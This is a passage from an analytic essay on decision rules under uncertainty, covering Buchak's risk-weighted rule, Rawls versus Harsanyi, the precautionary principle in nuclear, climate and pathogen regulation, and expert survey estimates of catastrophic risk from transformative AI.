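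The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps a single probability but changes how much it counts. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that a rational person may care about the worst outcomes more than their probabilities suggest. For an option with two outcomes, her rule starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting it. A common example is r(q) = q². The flight then scores

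0 + (0.999999)² × 1 ≈ 0.999998,

which is still above 0.999, so you should fly. Squaring roughly doubles a small risk, and the break-even probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

| | Score for the flight | Score for the New York job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.999999 | 0.999 | Fly |
| Hurwicz, 90 percent weight on the best outcome | 0.9 | 0.999 | Stay |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, crash risk up to 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | Fly |
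| Gilboa and Schmeidler, crash risk up to 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.999 | Stay |
| Buchak, with r(q) = q² | 0.999998 | 0.999 | Fly |

Harsanyi's example is therefore not an argument against caution in general, because someone who follows Buchak's rule is more cautious than Harsanyi allows and can still take the job in Chicago.

### Buchak's rule behind the veil

In a 2017 article, Buchak also applied her rule to the original position. Chung (2022) explains in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* that Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone. But she thinks that a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, and that the parties should use the most cautious attitude within that range. She calls the resulting principle relative prioritarianism, on which everyone's well-being counts, but that of the relatively worse-off counts for more.

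To see how this works, take the earlier societies with utilities of 2, 8 and 11 and of 4, 5 and 6. Expected utility favours the first society and maximin the second. Under Buchak's rule with r(q) = q², a party is sure of at least the lowest utility, has a 2/3 chance of at least the middle one and a 1/3 chance of the highest. The first society scores

2 + (2/3)² × (8 − 2) + (1/3)² × (11 − 8) = 5,

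and the second scores about 4.56. These sums give the worst-off person five times the weight of the best-off and the middle person three times, but the first society still wins. If the parties are more cautious and use r(q) = q³, the scores are about 3.89 and 4.33, so the second society wins. Everything depends on how cautious a reasonable person may be.

Buchak's rule doesn't give Rawls the protection he wants for minorities either. In the example of the religious minority, r(q) = q² lowers the threshold from 4.8 percent of the population to about 2.4 percent, but smaller minorities still lose their freedom. Like expected utility, the rule satisfies continuity as long as r rises smoothly, so a small enough risk is always worth taking for a better prize.

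*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* criticises Buchak's defence of the principle, arguing that her principle fails for the question about distribution that Rawls asked and that her equal-chance assumption is untenable. Rawls had made a similar complaint about Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption. Buchak changes how the parties respond to probabilities but doesn't explain why they should assign probabilities at all.

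According to Chung, Stefánsson instead varies the assumption about unknown odds. If the parties, like most people in Ellsberg's experiment, prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, they arrive at a form of egalitarianism that he calls distribution-sensitive utilitarianism. One lesson he considers is that the veil of ignorance cannot settle the debate between theories of distribution, because slight changes in the set-up favor different theories.

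### Different moral ideals

Virginia Tech's *Moehler publishes on the Rawls Harsanyi dispute* (2018) summarizes an article in which the philosopher Michael Moehler argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reach different principles because they start from different moral assumptions and model different moral ideals. He does not think the dispute is mainly about applying decision theory correctly. He concludes that neither of them wins, but that the dispute clarifies which ideals a person has to accept to arrive at either theory.

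Harsanyi's moral defence of equal chances is good evidence for this, and so is Rawls's concern with agreements that people could honestly keep. Rawls also complained that utilitarians treat a whole society like one person who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. In a society, the people who lose are often not the people who gain.

Chung asks why the better-off don't have the same complaint about the difference principle, since it also requires some people to accept less so that others can have more. Rawls answers that the better-off already benefit from a system of cooperation that depends on everyone, and that they had no prior claim to those benefits. Someone can accept or reject that answer without having any view about maximin.

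A more recent exchange shows how the moral disagreement recurs even when people try to argue only about rationality. Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the principle even if they had no probabilities about who they are. For example, suppose a society consists of Ann and Bob. One policy gives each of them a utility of 5. The other tosses a fair coin and gives 100 to the winner and 4 to the loser. If we apply the difference principle to the final results, it requires the equal policy, because the worst-off person gets 5 rather than 4. But the coin toss has an expected utility of 52 for each of them. A party behind the veil doesn't need probabilities about which of them she is, because the coin toss is the better prospect for both. The coin's odds are also known, and Rawls never recommended maximin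 for known odds.

Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson has to assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. In the coin toss, for example, Ann and Bob would each be sensible to take the bet alone, but if they adopt it as a policy for their society, one of them is certain to end up with 4 and may ask why the other should have 96 more. Harsanyi would reply that the loser agreed to a fair gamble, but whether that reply is good enough is a moral question.

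Chung tries to settle the dispute without relying on a decision rule or a moral ideal. He models an economy in which people respond to incentives, and finds that when their productive abilities differ enough, everyone is better off under utilitarianism than under Rawls's two principles. If so, the parties can choose utilitarianism without knowing any probabilities, because they would do better under it whoever they turned out to be. This argument would be decisive in societies where Chung's conditions hold, because Rawls could no longer say that utilitarianism sacrifices the worst-off. Where the conditions don't hold, some people do better under one theory and some under the other, so the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls remains.

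### What people choose in experiments

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes their experiments, in which groups of five students discussed four principles for distributing income:

- maximise the lowest income, as in the difference principle
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income
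- maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle. If it wanted a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap, it also had to set the amount. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them accordingly, so the chosen principle affected their earnings.

Three hypothetical societies show how the principles differ. The first has a lowest income of $10,000 and an average of $25,000, the second has $14,000 and $23,000, and the third has $16,000 and $18,000. Maximising the average selects the first society, and maximising the lowest income selects the third. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of $12,000 selects the second.

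Of 81 groups, 63 chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average without a minimum, seven chose to limit the income gap, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. The most popular principle is close to the proposal Hare made against Rawls, and to what Rawls later called restricted utility. This result counts against the expectation that ordinary people would reason their way to the difference principle. But the students were dividing small sums of money, and none risked slavery or religious persecution. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the basic liberties, for which Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest.

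In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman report seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push one person to his death. Participants who had first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people were more likely to approve of pushing him. This fits Harsanyi's theory, but the researchers had told participants to assume equal chances, as Harsanyi does.

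Laura Weidinger and colleagues got a result closer to Rawls's view in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In five studies, 2,508 participants chose between two principles for a group's AI assistant, which could either help the worst-off members or do whatever produced the most for the group as a whole. People who didn't know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

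The researchers found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain these choices. Participants behind the veil more often gave fairness as their reason, without prompting. That supports Moehler's view that the original position draws on moral ideals as well as on caution. The result doesn't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because their groups could choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum and Weidinger's participants could not.

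## Maximin in decisions about nuclear power, climate and new technology

Some government choices resemble the original position more than Harsanyi's example of a flight to Chicago. An official deciding whether to allow a new technology may have no accident record to consult, may be unable to reverse the decision, and is choosing for people who will have to live with the result. In the United States the usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which weights a policy's gains and losses by their probabilities, much as expected utility does, but mostly measures them in money. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the method has been at the core of federal rulemaking since 1981, but has a blind spot where nobody can quantify the probability of a disaster. Several philosophers and lawyers have proposed maximin for such cases.

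### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The social theorist Jon Elster compared nuclear power with fossil fuels in *Risk, Uncertainty and Nuclear Power* (1979). Maximin favours fossil fuels because the worst consequence of nuclear power is worse. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), Elster recommends maximin only when the chooser can identify the worst case and the options have equally good best outcomes. The second condition means that the cautious option gives up nothing if all goes well, so it is stricter than Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about further gains. Elster also argues that economies can grow without using more energy, and that welfare need not depend on growth, because much of what people buy matters to them only if it puts them ahead of others. If he is right, a society could give up nuclear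 power without losing much.

Expected-value reasoning gives little weight to the worst-case meltdown that settles the matter under maximin. Hansson, in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, quotes a 1985 calculation in which the worst meltdown normally considered kills 50,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, or one every 2,000 years. According to the calculation, this is about 2 percent of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

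But no operating record could confirm a probability of 1 in 100 million, because 500 reactors running for 50 years would provide only 25,000 reactor-years. If the true probability were a thousand times higher, the expected death toll from this kind of accident alone would be one per reactor every two years, and there would still be a good chance of seeing no such accident in those 25,000 reactor-years.

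Elster's comparison also looks "badly out of date", as Sunstein says. The worst consequences of burning fossil fuels now include catastrophic climate change, so maximin may well favour nuclear power. People who use probabilities also have to revise their conclusions when they learn of a new danger, but they can do so gradually as the evidence comes in. Under maximin, a new danger can reverse the choice as soon as someone adds it to the list of possible outcomes, however unlikely it is.

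In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a choice in which both options risked disaster. A country could keep its nuclear weapons to deter a rival, which might end in nuclear war, or it could disarm on its own, which might end in domination by the rival. If nuclear war is the worse outcome, maximin favours disarmament. Kavka's disaster avoidance principle instead favours the option less likely to end in disaster, which he thought was deterrence.

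Kavka meant the principle for people who can't put reliable numbers on the disasters but can say which is more likely, and only for disasters of roughly similar badness. Without that restriction, following it would mean choosing a 1 percent chance of a billion deaths over a 2 percent chance of a million. The principle requires more information than maximin, but it still gives an answer when every option could end badly.

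### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Environmental law addresses action under incomplete evidence through the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak versions like this one quite sensible. They rule out one excuse for inaction but don't settle what to do. Stronger versions demand precautions whenever serious harm is possible, so they would require Harsanyi's passenger to stay in New York because the plane might crash.

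The philosopher Stephen Gardiner sought a middle position in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He adopts Rawls's three conditions and argues that we should act to avoid the worst case when all of them hold. He illustrates this with a choice between two options. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might prefer A. But if you have no idea how likely it is, and the most you can gain from A is another $50, choosing A looks foolhardy.

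Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. The climate system is so complex that nobody can reliably predict how large the damage will be, when it will come or who will suffer it. The damage could be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would cost a great deal, but people say the world economy could bear that cost, especially compared with what climate change might cost.

The claim about costs is the weakest. Sunstein replies that a government following maximin would spend so much on cutting emissions that energy prices would rise steeply, probably causing more unemployment and poverty. Costs that are manageable for the world economy can still matter a great deal to the people who bear them. Gardiner's argument better fits Rawls's later wording, which requires only that the guaranteed outcome be satisfactory. A rich country could probably pay for deep cuts and remain a satisfactory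 place to live, but it is harder to claim that the outcome would be satisfactory for a family still waiting for electricity.

Sunstein also suspects that the principle is trivial where it clearly applies. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should pay it, and they don't need a theory to see that. In Hubin's rewritten version of Rawls's table, choosing the safe option also meant giving up almost nothing. Policies that people argue about rarely require so little sacrifice. Thalos (2009), in *There Is No Core to Precaution*, doubts even the clear cases. She argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

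### Does "realistic" bring probabilities back?

Gardiner adds to Rawls's conditions a requirement that the outcomes considered be realistic. Without it, anyone could block a policy by inventing a catastrophe, much as the mugger in the Pascal's mugging problem gets a wallet by inventing a reward.

This addition doesn't answer the flight example, because plane crashes are realistic. Under Gardiner's principle, Harsanyi's passenger may still fly, but only because the flight doesn't meet Rawls's conditions. The addition also doesn't help with the flight on a new airline, where Rawls's relaxed conditions led to an overcautious choice, because a crash was a credible threat there too.

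Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that agencies can't set a threshold of plausibility without using probabilities, because the threshold has to depend on the danger. A 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. Once agencies have these numbers, he says, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

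This doesn't quite follow, because a threat can be credible when scientists know how it could come about, even if they can't say how likely it is. Warming might release methane from beneath the Arctic permafrost, for example, which would cause more warming. Knowing this mechanism is enough to distinguish the threat from the mugger's story.

However, having a mechanism is not always enough to make an outcome "realistic". Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. They could describe how it would happen, but the chance was extremely slim. Gardiner's principle might have stopped the accelerator if "realistic" only requires a mechanism. Excluding extremely improbable outcomes as well would require somebody to judge the probability.

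That judgement can be quite rough. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. If the accelerator is worth $6 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000, and physicists who can show that the risk is far below this don't need to say whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion. If human survival is valued more highly, they would have to show that the risk is lower still. So the realism requirement does reintroduce probabilities, but as a rough upper limit, which is much easier to supply than the precise figure that cost-benefit analysis seems to require.

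### Caution without maximin

A person can care about the victims of a catastrophe without adopting maximin. Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, starts from the critics' complaint that weak forms of the precautionary principle are vacuous, while strong ones lack a justification and lead to inconsistent choices. He argues that a prioritarian principle can capture the precautionary approach instead. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On the ordinary version of prioritarianism, this priority depends only on the recipient's own level of well-being, while on Buchak's relative version it depends on how the recipient compares with others.

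Suppose that a strict climate policy would leave the next generation with a well-being of 81. Without the policy, they would have 100 if warming is mild and 4 if it is catastrophic. If the probability of catastrophe is p, doing nothing has an expected well-being of 100 − 96p, so without extra weight for the badly off, the policy is better when p is above about 20 percent. A prioritarian might measure the moral value of each outcome by the square root of its well-being, which gives 9 for the policy and either 10 or 2 for doing nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected moral value of 10 − 8p, and the policy is better when p is above 12.5 percent.

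The prioritarian calculation is more cautious than the ordinary one but, unlike maximin, lets a large enough cost count against the policy. It needs a value for p, however, so on its own it doesn't help an official who has none.

The philosopher John Broome (2012) defends expected utility for climate policy and points out that its axioms are not limited to cases with objective probabilities. He also stresses that climate change is irreversible and might lead to a terrible catastrophe, so using expected utility doesn't mean ignoring the worst case.

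### Sunstein's four conditions

Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gave his general verdict on the rule in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A discussion paper from November 2019 calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy, and the journal's abstract of *Maximin* says more mildly that it is "not a good idea". The reason is the same in both. The rule is likely to make people worse off. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, names four conditions under which it is attractive. The examples and the figures for the dam are illustrative:

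- The worst case is very bad and not improbable. A dam has a 10 percent chance of failing and causing $20 billion of damage, and repairing it costs $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the repair is worthwhile.
- The worst case is highly improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still too high. If the $6 billion accelerator had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, the expected loss would be $60 billion.
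- Officials face Knightian uncertainty and can't assign probabilities at all, as may happen in the first weeks of a pandemic.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", which make very bad outcomes more likely than usual. Climate change may be like this.

In the dam and accelerator cases, cost-benefit analysis already gives the right answer, and maximin gives the same one. Harsanyi said maximin is reasonable only in cases like these. Only cases involving Knightian uncertainty or fat tails could justify a real concession to Rawls.

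Stock prices have fat tails, unlike people's heights, which have thin tails (nobody has ever been nine feet tall). Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent, while we would expect a maximum of about 16 percent from a normal distribution with the same average and spread.

Scientists estimate a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more than five. If the tail of the probability distribution is thin, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it is fat, the chance of more than ten is above 1 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that we don't know which it is. An official could therefore be fairly confident about the middle of the range and still have very little idea how likely the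 worst outcomes are.

Weitzman also showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail. Society should then spend almost all its income on preventing a catastrophe, and cost-benefit analysis becomes as extreme as maximin. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be worse than human extinction, and that extinction isn't infinitely bad. But he admits that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst caps the loss. He proposed that federal guidance tell agencies to begin with the numbers and also to argue in words for any policy that relies on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. This is sensible advice, but it gives officials no rule for cases where the two conflict.

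Sunstein also warns that a regulator who looks only at the worst outcome will ignore any small or unknown chance that a new technology will produce a "miracle". He thinks fat tails and Knightian uncertainty support maximin less clearly when removing the danger would cost a great deal or destroy very large gains.

### When officials have no probabilities

Sunstein is more favorable to maximin in his 2024 paper, which separates pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, where officials know only that a value lies within some range. Bounded uncertainty is often harmless. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can say which part of the range is more likely. The decision is harder when the range includes both good and terrible results.

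Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. Sunstein argues that this is wrong under pure uncertainty, when the odds are unknown. Refusing a great benefit because of a known one-in-a-million danger shows extreme risk aversion, but refusing it with no idea of the odds doesn't show how much risk a person would accept. He grants that the objection can hold when the uncertainty is bounded. For example, if officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin still requires them to eliminate it, no matter what they must give up to do so.

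Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as an incoherent idea for practical policy. People who say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train to work, so in his view they must think the risk is negligible. Policymakers can't avoid choosing either, because doing nothing is also a policy. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers also reflect judgements about risk. We could infer probabilities from what the dogs do, he argues, but that wouldn't show that they never face uncertainty.

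The example of the dogs is a fair objection, because a choice can fit a probability without showing that the chooser has one. Harsanyi's election bets had the same weakness. Phillips-Robins has a better argument, which is that the remedy for poor estimates is to improve them, because the biases that distort them also distort people's cautious intuitions.

When officials lack better estimates, Sunstein would have them ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably allow the technology, since a loss of $10 million may not matter much.

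Break-even probabilities explain why this works. If those are the only two outcomes, allowing the technology has the higher expected value unless the loss is more than 99.5 percent likely. If the technology might instead gain $10 million or lose $2 billion, a ban is better once the probability of the loss is above about 0.5 percent. Officials need to know very little about the probabilities when the possible gain and loss differ this much in size, but much more when both are enormous.

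Sunstein puts AI among the hard cases. He asks whether the chance that it will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. But he doesn't conclude that governments should eliminate AI's worst cases no matter what they give up, because that would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

He concludes that decision theory cannot settle such cases. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he applies this to AI as well as to pandemics and climate change. He adds that these measures will help us sleep at night, and that if we take too many precautions, "so be it".

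That is hard to reconcile with an example he gives a little earlier. In it, a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and another thousand dangers that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If the society spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for dangers that are almost certain to happen, so taking too many precautions could itself be disastrous.

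### When precautions have worst cases of their own

Precautions can also cause the very kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Phillips-Robins mentions research on dangerous pathogens, which might provide the tools to stop the next pandemic or might start one. A regulator who has to decide whether to ban it faces a table like this:

| | A pathogen escapes from the laboratory | A natural outbreak that the research could stop | Neither |
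|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | Pandemic | No pandemic | No pandemic |
| Ban the research | No pandemic | Pandemic | No pandemic |

The worst outcome in both rows is a pandemic. If the two pandemics would be equally bad, maximin ranks the options equally, and a strong precautionary principle would forbid both. This is why Sunstein calls the principle paralysing. The principle seems to favour the ban only if we ignore the natural outbreak.

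Gardiner's principle avoids this contradiction because it requires a precaution only where the precaution itself leads to an outcome people can accept. A ban that might allow a pandemic doesn't qualify, so the regulator has to use some other rule, such as Kavka's, and ask which pandemic is more likely. But this defence makes the principle much narrower. Many policies that people want to justify by precaution have serious risks on both sides, and the principle would give no guidance on those.

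Defenders can also deny that the two sides are usually so evenly matched. An expensive climate policy could push people into poverty, which would be terrible but less bad than a global catastrophe. Defenders can still use maximin to choose between those outcomes, although the poverty counts against the claim that people care little about what they give up. The realism requirement should also apply to both sides. A vague hope that the research might one day help against an outbreak is not a good reason to say that the ban risks a pandemic.

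But a critic can demand the same of the feared laboratory escape. If both threats are credible, a regulator has to estimate how likely each one is and how much the ban would change that likelihood. Even rough estimates might be enough to make the choice, but maximin does not use them.

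## Transformative AI: how likely disaster is, and how well anyone knows

Harsanyi's passenger is foolish to stay in New York because the crash is so unlikely, and people who worry about a catastrophe from AI have faced a similar criticism. For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) interviewed six researchers and philosophers about a proposed principle that planning for AI disasters should match their expected impact. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, said that even a small probability of extinction matters a great deal once you multiply it by all the people it would affect. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University warned that such large numbers would "break the formula every time" in an expected-utility calculation. His example was a catastrophe, from AI or perhaps an asteroid, that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability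 of only 0.000001 percent.

Lin's probability of 1 in 100 million implies 83 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive. At Posner's minimum figure of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, the expected loss is $6 million, which is too small to rule out a technology worth billions. The expected-loss formula fails only if it also counts people who would never be born. With ten quadrillion of them, the same probability implies 100 million expected lives lost. This is Pascal's mugging again, and it is a problem for expected utility as well as for maximin.

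Lin chose the number to make a point about arithmetic, not to estimate the risk from AI. His warning applies to people who argue that any probability of disaster above zero is enough. The median estimate among AI researchers, however, is now 10 percent, ten million times Lin's figure. Their estimates may be flawed, but these researchers are not obsessed with tiny probabilities.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

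The 10 percent comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the fourth survey, held in December 2024. One question was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 25th percentile was 1 percent and the 75th was 25 percent, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

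*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the median answer to this question in 2023 was 5 percent, from 1,321 people. The median doubled to 10 percent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People like round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so the median can double when a few of them change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in the 2023 round, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 round the share was 51 percent across three versions of the question.

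The answers vary with the question's wording, which is a reason not to take them literally. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey has several versions of the question. One asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, and another asks only about cases caused by human inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, yet in 2023 its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with well-founded probabilities should not produce this pattern.

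The sample has weaknesses too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and that about 10 percent of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks narrower, dated questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can by then match or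 surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The second scenario is closer to transformative AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament, described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The AI experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and the superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. Their estimates for extinction were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent, respectively.

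| | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Tournament of 2022, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament of 2022, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel of 2026, experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
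| Panel of 2026, experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

The three figures of 10 or 12 percent measure different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, because humans live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. It adds that a probability of extinction means little without a time span. A 10 percent risk is about 0.1 percent a year if spread evenly over a century, and about 1 percent a year if spread evenly over a decade.

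Some estimates concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes, where "catastrophic" means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The institute's panel gave at most a 25 percent chance by 2031 to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The risks are surely not independent, and the 272 experts also counted slow harms such as unemployment, but the two groups of experts still seem far apart on dangers that are much easier to picture than extinction.

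### The aeroplane whose engineers fear a crash

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used one of these figures in a *New York Times* essay. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. They reported that half of more than 700 AI researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

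AI Impacts' 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but the figure comes from a question about losing control of AI that went to a random subset, and only 162 people answered it. So about 80 researchers gave at least 10 percent, not about 370. On the broader question, which went to another subset, the median was 5 percent. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) also gives a median of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, the same as in 2016. The essay therefore overstated the survey's findings. The December 2024 round has since come close to supporting the claim, with 51 percent of 1,489 researchers giving at least 10 percent.

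This aeroplane is far more dangerous than Harsanyi's. When he was writing, the risk of dying on an American flight was about 1 in 2.3 million, so a 10 percent risk is about 230,000 times as high. At that risk, a passenger should board only if the dull job in New York is worth less than 90 percent as much to them as the excellent one in Chicago. Nearly everyone would stay at home, and Harsanyi would agree with them. If the 10 percent figure is right, the comparison is an ordinary expected-utility argument and does not depend on maximin.

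The estimate of AI risk is the weak point. Barnett could estimate the risk of flying because he had data on tens of millions of flights and a handful of crashes. Aircraft engineers can also test a wing until it breaks. AI Impacts surveyed people who write papers about AI, few of whom have studied how a technology could kill everyone, and they had no comparable record to base their estimates on.

The question also gave no date, while a flight ends in a few hours. And some respondents may have meant disempowerment rather than death. A passenger who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing all say over where the plane goes has good reason to object, but not quite the same reason as one who expects to die.

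### Whether the estimates have any basis

Rawls wanted probabilities to rest on particular facts. The most obvious such facts would be past cases, but no technology has yet caused human extinction. Under Laplace's rule for such situations, the chance of a disaster in the next trial, after n trials without one, is 1/(n + 2). The rule does not specify what to count as a trial, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If transformative AI is the thirty-first major technology, the chance is 1/32, or about 3 percent. If it is one more invention after a million others, the chance is about one in a million. Someone who compares AI to a more intelligent species arriving on the planet would reject both counts and expect a higher risk.

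With no past cases to go on, experts disagree widely. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

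A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the probability at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak. Still others said that far too little is known to make an estimate. Sunstein takes the same view of such questions, and it is close to Rawls's first condition.

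Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has expressed both positions. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible if he meant the number only to express how worried he thinks it is reasonable to be.

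Disagreement matters less when people can settle it by sharing what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 by bringing together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their forecasts closer together, but even the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

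Estimates also depend on who answers. In the study of a public event at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question before the speakers began, and the median answer was around 50 percent. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the question asked about AI development that continues "unimpeded", so their answer isn't comparable with the researchers' 5 percent. But researchers also choose their field and whether to reply to a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for framing the question in a way that promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat.

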